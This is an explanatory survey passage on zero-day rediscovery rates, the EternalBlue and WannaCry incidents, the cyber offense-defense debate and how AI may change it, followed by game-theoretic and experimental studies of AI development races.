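The rate also depends on whose flaws one starts from. Suppose attackers hold 200 flaws, public researchers have found 10,000, and 80 are on both lists. Then researchers have found 40% of the attackers' flaws, but attackers have found only 0.8% of the researchers'. Ablon and Bogart measured the first kind of percentage, the share of a private collection that became public. Rescorla's *p*, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw a friendly researcher knows about, resembles the second. A government deciding whether to keep an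 exploit needs a third figure, the overlap between its own collection and a rival government's, which nobody outside those governments can measure.

All of the RAND data came from one supplier, Busby, who held back some exploits because they were too sensitive. Some exploits that looked secret may have been known to others who kept silent. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience they last about a year on average and three years at most. The exploits Busby bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so the long lives may belong to exploits that a skilled team develops itself and guards well. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a higher rediscovery rate than RAND the same year. They studied flaws in browsers, Android and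 OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

Even by the higher estimates of rediscovery, most flaws still have only one known finder after a year, which gives a government some reason to keep an exploit it wants to use. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* examined the American procedure for deciding whether to tell makers about flaws. It concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose the flaws that the National Security Agency (NSA) holds.

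### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. The NSA used it first, for more than five years, according to officials who spoke to the Washington Post. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. In early 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw, according to the Post.

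| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a fix for the versions of Windows it still supports | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry worm spreads worldwide | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom. Europol, the European police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. In England, the worm disrupted about a third of NHS hospital and other trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Britain's National Audit Office reported that all the infected NHS organisations had Windows machines that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the worm the same day by registering a web address that it checked before spreading.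 The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

An organisation that took 63 days to install the fix, the average that Landolt and colleagues use, would still have been exposed when WannaCry arrived 59 days after the fix was released. Windows XP users had more reason to be unprotected, because Microsoft had stopped supporting XP in 2014 and offered them a free fix only after the worm had started to spread. But Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that almost all the infected machines it could see ran Windows 7, for which the fix had been available since March.

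Wider patching would have prevented nearly all of WannaCry's damage but only part of NotPetya's. NotPetya's makers, whom the United States and Britain identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a company, it spread with EternalBlue and a second stolen exploit that the same patch blocked. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. A company could therefore have patched every computer and still lost many of them. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, and the Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost between $250 million and $300 million.

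Some attacks came before the fix, including the NSA's own operations. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a spying group had also been using a variant of related NSA tools since March 2016. The group, which other researchers link to China, may have copied the tools from attacks it observed. So a government that stores an exploit has to consider theft and imitation as well as the chance that somebody else finds the flaw. In November 2017 the White House published its rules, until then largely secret, for deciding whether to keep or disclose a flaw.

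A few targets are so well guarded that an attacker needs a zero-day, as the makers of Stuxnet did when they sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Ablon and Bogart point out that most attacks use flaws that are already public, because so many machines never get the fix. Two weeks after serious flaws in OpenSSL were announced in 2002, Rescorla found that more than two-thirds of the web servers he sampled were still vulnerable. Some machines stay vulnerable for much longer. Conficker, a worm from 2008, used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and six years later it was still on nearly a million computers.

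## The argument over whether cyberspace favours attackers, 2009 to 2026

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and it spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified networks, ready to copy files to servers abroad. In June 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the Pentagon to merge its scattered cyber units into a single Cyber Command. His deputy, William Lynn (2010), disclosed the breach in *Defending a New Domain* and explained the thinking behind the new strategy: "In cyberspace, the offense has the upper hand."

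### The Pentagon's reasons

Lynn traced the attackers' advantage to the design of the internet. Its builders wanted people to connect and add new things easily, and they cared less about security or verifying identities. Attacking was also cheap. A dozen determined programmers who found one flaw might steal war plans or disrupt the military's supply network, without paying for stealth aircraft or carriers. The Pentagon had to look after 15,000 networks and seven million devices. In a talk about the article, Lynn added that some commercial security programs had 5 million to 10 million lines of code, while the average piece of malicious software had 170 lines.

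Lynn also thought that threats of retaliation would work badly. A missile shows where it came from, but investigators may take months to identify an intruder or never manage to, and many intruders work through hijacked computers in neutral countries. A terrorist group may own nothing worth attacking in return. He concluded that defenders had to discourage attacks mainly by making them fail.

Huntley and Shives's *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* notes another common argument, that attackers choose when and where to strike. A criminal can wait for a holiday weekend or for news of a new flaw, while defenders have to be ready every day. Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* disputes the belief that attackers have the advantage, but describes it as a growing consensus among American commanders and policymakers. By the logic of Jervis's security dilemma, such a belief can itself push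 governments to arm and to strike early.

Some of Lynn's evidence is weak. The length of a security program is a poor measure of what defence costs, because a company writes the program once and sells it to thousands of customers. A 170-line attack program is also useless without a way into the target's system. Other facts in Lynn's article point to poor management, rather than the internet's design, as the problem. The Pentagon took 81 months on average to get a new computer system working after first funding it, whereas Apple developed the iPhone in 24. Better management could shorten that delay, and stricter rules about flash drives could have stopped the 2008 break-in.

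### Slayton's reply and the cost of Stuxnet

Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that cyberspace as a whole has no offense-defense balance, and that one can only compare a particular attacker with a particular defender over a particular goal. She subtracts the cost of each side's operation from its value and compares the results, whereas most earlier writers had compared only the costs.

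Slayton, who teaches at Cornell University, accepts that complicated software helps attackers in one respect. If both sides hunt for flaws scattered at random through a huge program, the defenders will probably not find every flaw before an attacker finds one. But a software company can check for common errors before selling a program, and defenders have full access to their own systems while an outsider sees only part of them. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she attributes most failures of defence to bad management, and most successful attacks to attackers having simple goals, such as copying files, which is much easier than making a machine break in a chosen way without anyone noticing.

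Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Like most researchers, she attributes it to the United States and Israel. It used four zero-day flaws in Windows to get onto the right computers, but the attackers also had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Engineers tend to pass on such details in person and never write them down, so collecting them took human spies, who are expensive and can be caught. Both sides spent most of their money on skilled people, including hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months.

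On cost alone, the defender did better. But the fate of Iran's programme was worth far more to both sides than they spent, so the attackers may still have thought the operation worthwhile. Slayton warns against complacency about power stations and factories, because a determined government may attack even when the costs favour the defender.

Slayton's measure is hard to apply because the value of an operation depends on who is judging it. Her comparison also relies on estimates, since the attackers' budget is secret, and it covers only one unusually well-guarded plant. NotPetya did enormous damage, but its makers did not need to produce a precise physical effect. The two cases are compatible, since Slayton agrees that breaking into information systems is often cheap.

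She also argued that attack and defence require similar skills, and that one of the best ways to protect a system is to hire people to break into it. She concluded that a government can keep its hackers in practice on its own networks and has less reason to stockpile secret flaws, which leave its own infrastructure exposed. Her brief appeared in February 2017, two months before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

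States have used cyber weapons less dramatically than talk of an attacker's advantage might suggest. A study published by the Cato Institute found that few cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 sought a decisive effect, and that attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. These findings are poor evidence of how hard attacking is, since a government may hold back for political reasons. They also don't rule out large losses from spying. Lynn thought the theft of intellectual property might be the most significant cyber threat to the United States in the long run.

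### Deception and the steps of an intrusion

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, two American political scientists, questioned the attacker's advantage on other grounds in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015). Intruders depend on deception, since they have to pass for legitimate users or stay hidden. This forces them to hold back against a complicated target, because one conspicuous move can expose the whole operation or bring retaliation.

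Defenders can deceive too. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who helped run the computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, noticed an intruder searching for military information. He planted fake documents about missile defence, and the intruder stayed connected long enough while copying them for telephone engineers to trace the call to Hanover in West Germany. Security teams now do the same with honeypots, computers that exist only as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to one, so a login is a strong sign of an intruder. But honeypots favour organisations that already have good security staff, because somebody has to build and watch them.

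Stoll's trap also shows that tracing an intruder is difficult but possible. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, by the American political scientist Joseph Nye, names three ways of discouraging attacks that depend little on knowing who the attacker is. Good defences make an attack less likely to be worth the effort. Countries that depend on each other may hurt themselves by attacking one another, even if the attacker is never identified. And a government may avoid an act that others regard as taboo.

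A single successful attack can require several steps, which the familiar claim that attackers need to succeed only once overlooks. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, install a program without alerting the antivirus software, and send data out without setting off an alarm for unusual traffic. If he faces five such steps and has an 80% chance of passing each unnoticed, he will get through all five only 33% of the time. If he can try ten times with the same chance, though, he has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

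The second figure assumes that a failed attempt doesn't lower his chance on the next one. If each failure showed the defenders enough about his methods to halve that chance, ten attempts would give him only a 52% chance of getting in. So an attacker's chance of success rises with the number of attempts, falls with the number of steps, and depends a good deal on what defenders learn from a failure. Some flaws remove most of the steps. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the example of Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let outsiders read other people's private information directly from a website's server.

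### When both sides search harder

AI makes it easier for everyone to look for flaws, which has much the same effect as giving both sides more searchers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model this case in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, counting everyone with an interest in fixing a system's flaws as a single defender.

Let the software contain *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The defender misses a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to end up with

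*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days, provided neither side has run out of flaws to find. If both find the same share *x*, then *A* and *D* both equal *xN*, and the expression becomes *N*·*x*(1 − *x*). It is largest when each side finds half the flaws.

The figures in this table are an illustration, not data. They assume 100 flaws, each of which either side finds independently with chance *x*.

| Chance *x* that a side finds a given flaw | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
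|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that only the attacker holds, on average | 9 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the attacker holds at least one | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| Flaws he can use if the target installs only 80% of fixes | 9 | 30 | 25 | 21 | 20 |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker flaws that nobody else knows about. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, nearly every one the attacker discovers already has a fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first stage gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation.

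Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of an invasion. A wall along half a border gives almost no protection because the enemy can walk round it, but a wall along the whole border may hold. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the Germans came through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both France and Germany had had twice the resources. Lynn had used the same forts to warn against hiding behind fixed defences.

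More investment does not always help defenders in the end. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80% of the time. If ten missiles come, two get through on average, and if a hundred come, twenty do. The ship can't close every gap in its defences in the way that programmers can, in principle, fix every flaw in a program. Rescorla doubted that people searching for flaws were using up the supply, which in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would describe the early stage of investment.

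The middle row of the table is less reassuring for defenders than the top one. When both sides find 90% of the flaws, the attacker holds nine on average, so he almost certainly has at least one. If he needs only one, he is hardly worse off than when both sides find half. His chance of having one falls below 50% only after each side has found more than 99.3% of the flaws.

These results depend on three assumptions that Garfinkel and Dafoe state: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear during the search, and twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to the three stated assumptions preserve the basic pattern but can greatly change the size and timing of the effect.

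Whether the two sides search independently matters most in the early stage. If they use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, leaving the attacker with fewer than the formula predicts. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might have this effect. Rediscovery rates were low before such tools, which suggests that human searchers seldom found the same flaws.

Lohn compares two extreme cases to show that the protection a stronger AI gives defenders depends on how much its discoveries overlap with the attacker's. Suppose a strong defensive AI finds a million flaws and a weak offensive one finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a pool of 1.1 million, about 91 of the attacker's thousand will be unknown to the defender, so the defender's lead gives only limited safety and a weak attacker can still win. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has no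 flaws unknown to the defender, and the same lead protects the defender completely.

The assumption of instant fixes matters most for the late stage. In the last row of the table, the target installs 80% of the available fixes, and the attacker's stock of usable flaws levels off at about 20, however thoroughly everyone searches. If the target installs only half the fixes, the stock never declines and instead grows until it reaches 50. This is close to the situation of the organisations that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls trailing-edge, which run old software and have few security staff.

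New code delays saturation as well. Suppose each side has found 50 of 100 flaws, which leaves the attacker with 25 that the defender lacks. If programmers had written twice as much code, with 200 flaws, and each side still found 50, the attacker would have 37 or 38 that the defender lacks. AI can add flaws by helping programmers write more code, while also helping people search for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expected defenders to gain decisively only if defenders' tools found a large majority of flaws, faster than programmers introduced new ones.

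### Eighteen asymmetries

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, started from the older literature. He collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and asked how AI might change each.

| Asymmetry | What AI could change, according to Lohn |
|---|---|
| **In the defender's favour** | |
| Defenders design their own systems | Small organisations could set up systems as securely as large ones, but attackers might trick a defensive AI into harmful changes |
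| Defenders can limit the damage | AI could spot dangerous dependencies, but replacing people can remove the manual fallback |
| Defenders can watch their networks | AI can read more records than people can, but attackers can fool it |
| Defenders can add computing power | Intruders inside a network may have to make do with small models |
| Attackers must pass every layer | Faster detection helps defenders, and more attempts help attackers |
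| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defensive AIs can share discoveries, but easier tools bring in new attackers |
| Attacks take time | Faster attacks give less warning |
| Attacks risk retaliation | More reliable tools could make leaders readier to attack |
| Most attacks are illegitimate | Little changes directly |
| **In the attacker's favour** | |
| One success is enough | With more attempts, defenders must stop a larger share of them |
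| Attackers choose the target | Better defences leave fewer easy targets, but new software adds some |
| Attackers choose the time | Attackers already move fast, so defenders may gain more from speed |
| Attackers choose the goal | An AI could decide what to steal or break once it is inside |
| Targets are easy to find | More attacks leave more traces of the attackers |
| Defenders must keep systems running | AI could test patches and speed up their installation |
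| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Waiting for approval costs more when attackers speed up |
| Many programs share the same mistake | An AI that writes much of the world's code could repeat its errors or vary its methods |
| Many systems rely on one component | AI could map these dependencies or add to them |

Several entries depend on who can use the best models. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer computers and programs to protect. Otherwise, large organisations would remain the harder targets.

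The advantage in computing power depends on where the work takes place. Defenders can easily scan a gigabyte of their own software for flaws. An intruder in their network risks discovery by running a large model there or sending that much data out. But anyone can download an open-source program and search it on their own computers, with as much computing power as they can afford, so the defender's advantage disappears for some of the most widely used software.

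Lohn concludes that cyberspace has too many sides for a single answer, and he calls his assessments preliminary. He does not tally the eighteen arguments, and a tally would not show who has the advantage, because one argument, such as the bureaucracy of a large hospital, may matter more than five others combined. The list is useful for finding the point on which two forecasts differ.

### Forecasts about AI

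Most forecasts that name a winner expect attackers to gain first. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues at Berkeley, Santa Barbara and Stanford sorted the known uses of AI by how far each had spread, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. They found that most AI attacks on software had appeared only in research, while criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people. Defenders used it to detect threats and sort alerts, but seldom to rank or repair flaws. The researchers judged that AI had so far affected attack more than defence.

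The survey predicts that attackers will keep the advantage in the short term, and that defenders could gain it later if they cooperate and build safer systems. It also recommends giving defenders early access to new models. Some of its evidence is weak, though. It cites increases of 135% in social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and 260% in telephone fraud since ChatGPT's adoption, but the timing alone can't show that AI caused them. Most reports of real attacks describe only the damage, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. The survey also predates Mythos Preview, so its account of what models can do to software is out of date.

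A National Academies panel made a similar forecast in June 2026. It expects attackers to benefit in the near term because AI shortens their work more than defenders' work. Nadya Bliss, a panel member, told ASU News that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker (*AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*, 2026).

The panel thinks that over a longer period defenders could replace occasional checks with continuous ones, in which AI looks for flaws, repairs them and watches for intruders. Defenders can see their own systems in full, an advantage that attackers would find difficult to copy. The panel compares the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to protect them. It took major break-ins, new regulation and insurance to change that. The National Academies describe the work as a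 rapid consultation without formal findings or recommendations, so the forecast is expert judgement.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also expects attackers to gain first, but its explanation is that many security departments concentrate on complying with rules and will be slow to adopt new tools. It expects the largest organisations to benefit most from automated defence.

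In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers argued that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, mainly by letting them watch more systems and respond immediately. He warned that more capable models could change this. Others had usually expected attackers to gain first and defenders later.

One of Withers's reasons is the cost of running the best models. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $1,000 and a company uses 5,000 programs. Checking them all would cost $5 million, while an attacker could check 20 for $20,000 and hope to find a flaw in one. But most of the company's programs also run at thousands of other companies, so each program's maker could search it once for all its users. Withers's argument is strongest for software that a company wrote for its own use, because nobody else will pay to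 check it.

Withers also expects AI to carry out whole attacks without human help. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had predicted a decisive one. He attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that a sophisticated attack requires. An AI that did the work in days could make such attacks useful in a war. His last concern is that unreliable software hurts careful users more than reckless ones. A hospital can't let a defensive program shut down the wrong server, while a criminal may not care if his program damages machines he didn't target.

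Withers disagrees with Guo and colleagues about whether AI had helped attackers or defenders by 2025, but they largely counted different things as AI. Withers included older automated tools, which have long helped to detect attacks, while Guo's team looked only at recent large models and systems built on them.

The disagreement about the long run is more serious. The National Academies expect AI-based defence to grow with how much defenders can see of their own systems. Withers fears that its cost will grow just as fast, so defenders will have to leave some systems unchecked. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the National Academies think defenders can reach saturation, while Withers fears they won't be able to afford it.

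Lohn and the National Academies panel also differ about the near term. The panel regards patching as hard to speed up. Lohn thinks defenders may have more to gain from speed than attackers, who are already fast, and he sees the most room for improvement in getting defences widely installed. If he is right, organisations should fix known flaws faster as they adopt AI, whereas the panel's view implies that repair times will change little while exploits arrive sooner.

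## Models of an AI race, from 2013 on

Forecasts about attackers and defenders usually assume that stronger AI will arrive. Separately, researchers have studied why developers might hurry to build it. They began with mathematical models because for years nobody had good data on how AI developers behave under competition.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It appeared in 2013, and a journal version followed in 2016. Papers from 2026 that model pacing, such as *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, still cite it.

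### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins with an AI that works, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

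Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up stays behind if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

In the paper's model, the leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The runner-up could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is worth 0.3 to it (0.5 × 0.6).

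The leader wins in both cases, so the danger is that it drops precautions to stay ahead, not that a reckless laggard overtakes it.

### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less on cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

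| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams without it can do better by staying safe. In a race between two teams with complete enmity that know nothing about either team's capability, each has a 50% chance of winning if both are completely safe. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 55%, but one win in ten now ends in disaster. Its chance of winning without disaster falls to 49%, so it does better to stay safe.

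If the runner-up learns that it is only 0.05 behind, it can make certain of winning by cutting its safety to just under 0.95. The leader knows this and has to cut its own safety, which falls to 0.05 under the formula. A leader that learns it is far ahead can take full precautions, but in this example it was already taking them.

In the model, teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Which of the other two cases is safer varies. When capability matters little and enmity is low, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when all information is shared and 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

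Extra teams usually raise the risk, because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to the safest case, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies now publish test scores with new models, so rivals know much more about each other, though they can still only guess at what a competitor hasn't released. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

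In the model, the race ends only once, and the first team to finish takes everything. This poorly describes companies that release new AI systems every few months and can earn well from second place.

### When safety rules help or harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model the race as a series of rounds. In each round a developer works either safely, which costs extra, or unsafely, which is faster by a factor *s*. Developers earn a little from their products every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. The chance is *p* for a developer that is always unsafe and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time. A developer caught working unsafely in any round also earns nothing for that round.

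Some developers in the model always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, and the researchers calculated which strategies spread.

When the prize is large and close, the result depends on *s* and *p*. If everyone works unsafely, they finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. All of them would be better off working safely if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

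*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Safe work therefore spreads only at a higher level of risk, when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of a setback | What developers end up doing | What would earn them more | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
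| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Little or none |

At a 10% risk, for example, developers who all work unsafely earn 1.35 times as much as developers who all work safely, so a safety rule would cost them money. At a 60% risk they earn only 0.6 times as much, yet they still work unsafely. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, since a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

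The result changes when the prize is so distant that everyday income matters more. Copying a rival's last move then works well, because a developer that cuts corners faces an equally unsafe rival for many rounds. With the costs and benefits that Han and colleagues use and no chance of being caught, copiers do better than reckless developers once *p* exceeds 25%. But all of them would earn more from unsafe work until *p* reaches 50%. Between 25% and 50%, developers are therefore more careful than is best for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks.

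A regulator would therefore need to know how close the prize is, how much time unsafe work saves and how likely a setback is, but nobody can measure these well for AI. The advice also depends on defining social welfare as the developers' earnings alone.

### People as players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a version of this race for money. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

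| Your choice | You earn if your rival chose Safe | You earn if your rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The average was therefore nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly gave it as ten. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race, but the loser faced no such risk. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance of this loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

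After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict their choices.

The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, and even in the 90% version the risk of losing it is only 10%. That player's expected payoff is about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe in that version, each can expect about 7.

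The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title.

The evidence for this second finding is weaker than the title suggests. It comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and it is clearest when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Each additional step of lead then lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with a larger lead raising the odds of choosing Unsafe again. The experiment always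 had two competitors and the same prize, so it can't show how people would behave with less competition.

### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close, at 54%, but people's behavior varied more than any one model's.

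When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players and no such description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

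A language model can also play the game without keeping track of it. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%. They did not give this test to the seven models, so the differences between those models may partly reflect such mistakes. The results are weak evidence of how companies behave, but they are a reason for caution about using language models in place of people to study races.

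The human experiment is more useful, because it shows that ordinary people will take risks that leave both players worse off, even if they have no special taste for gambling. A similar experiment could test remedies, such as letting players make binding promises or fining unsafe choices. But neither experiment can show how much testing a company would skip. A company has lawyers and regulators, as well as a reputation to protect, and it stands to gain or lose far more than £2. Its managers also have to decide which work counts as safe, while the players could read it on a button.

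### Race talk and cooperation

All these models assume that developers see themselves as competitors in a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race as well as those of an actual race. A race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and talk of a race can contribute to both by convincing each side that the other won't wait. Kennedy's missile gap was an earlier false belief about a rival that helped to justify a build-up.

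In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such talk could raise *e*. But Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accept that some of it reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of skilled researchers and countries announcing that they intend to lead. Avoiding the word "race" wouldn't remove the incentives behind those changes. An anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) raises a related objection about governments. It argues that the idea of a race for supremacy hides much of the politics and economics that shape AI.

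In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield accepted that competition can make companies invest too little in safety, but argued that companies can often solve this problem. Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other, gain more from cooperating, lose less if a rival cheats, gain less by cheating themselves, and suffer more if everyone cheats.

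Each of these conditions except trust changes a number in the game between companies A and B. With the payoff for releasing first cut from 4 to 2.5, each company still needed assurance that the other would test. If the company left behind also gets 2.2 instead of 1, neither needs that assurance, because a company whose rival releases does better by testing than by releasing too, which would get it only 2. An agreement to share safety research could help raise the payoff for the company left behind, because it would fall less far behind.

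Some critics say the prisoner's dilemma doesn't describe the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a participant's own interest, because the prize may be smaller than people think and racing makes rivals more likely to race too. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, A's choice doesn't affect B's. But if A's restraint makes B more likely to wait, as it did among the copiers in Han and colleagues' model, A may do better by waiting.

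*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, players race even if a disaster would ruin all of them, however large the disaster. This can happen when a player expects its rival to go ahead anyway, because if it held back it would lose the prize and still face the disaster.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster harms every firm in the race equally. In Han and colleagues' model, the unsafe developer bears the setback, and in a variant its rivals do too, but no one outside the race does. In both models, developers are careful because they fear losing their own winnings.

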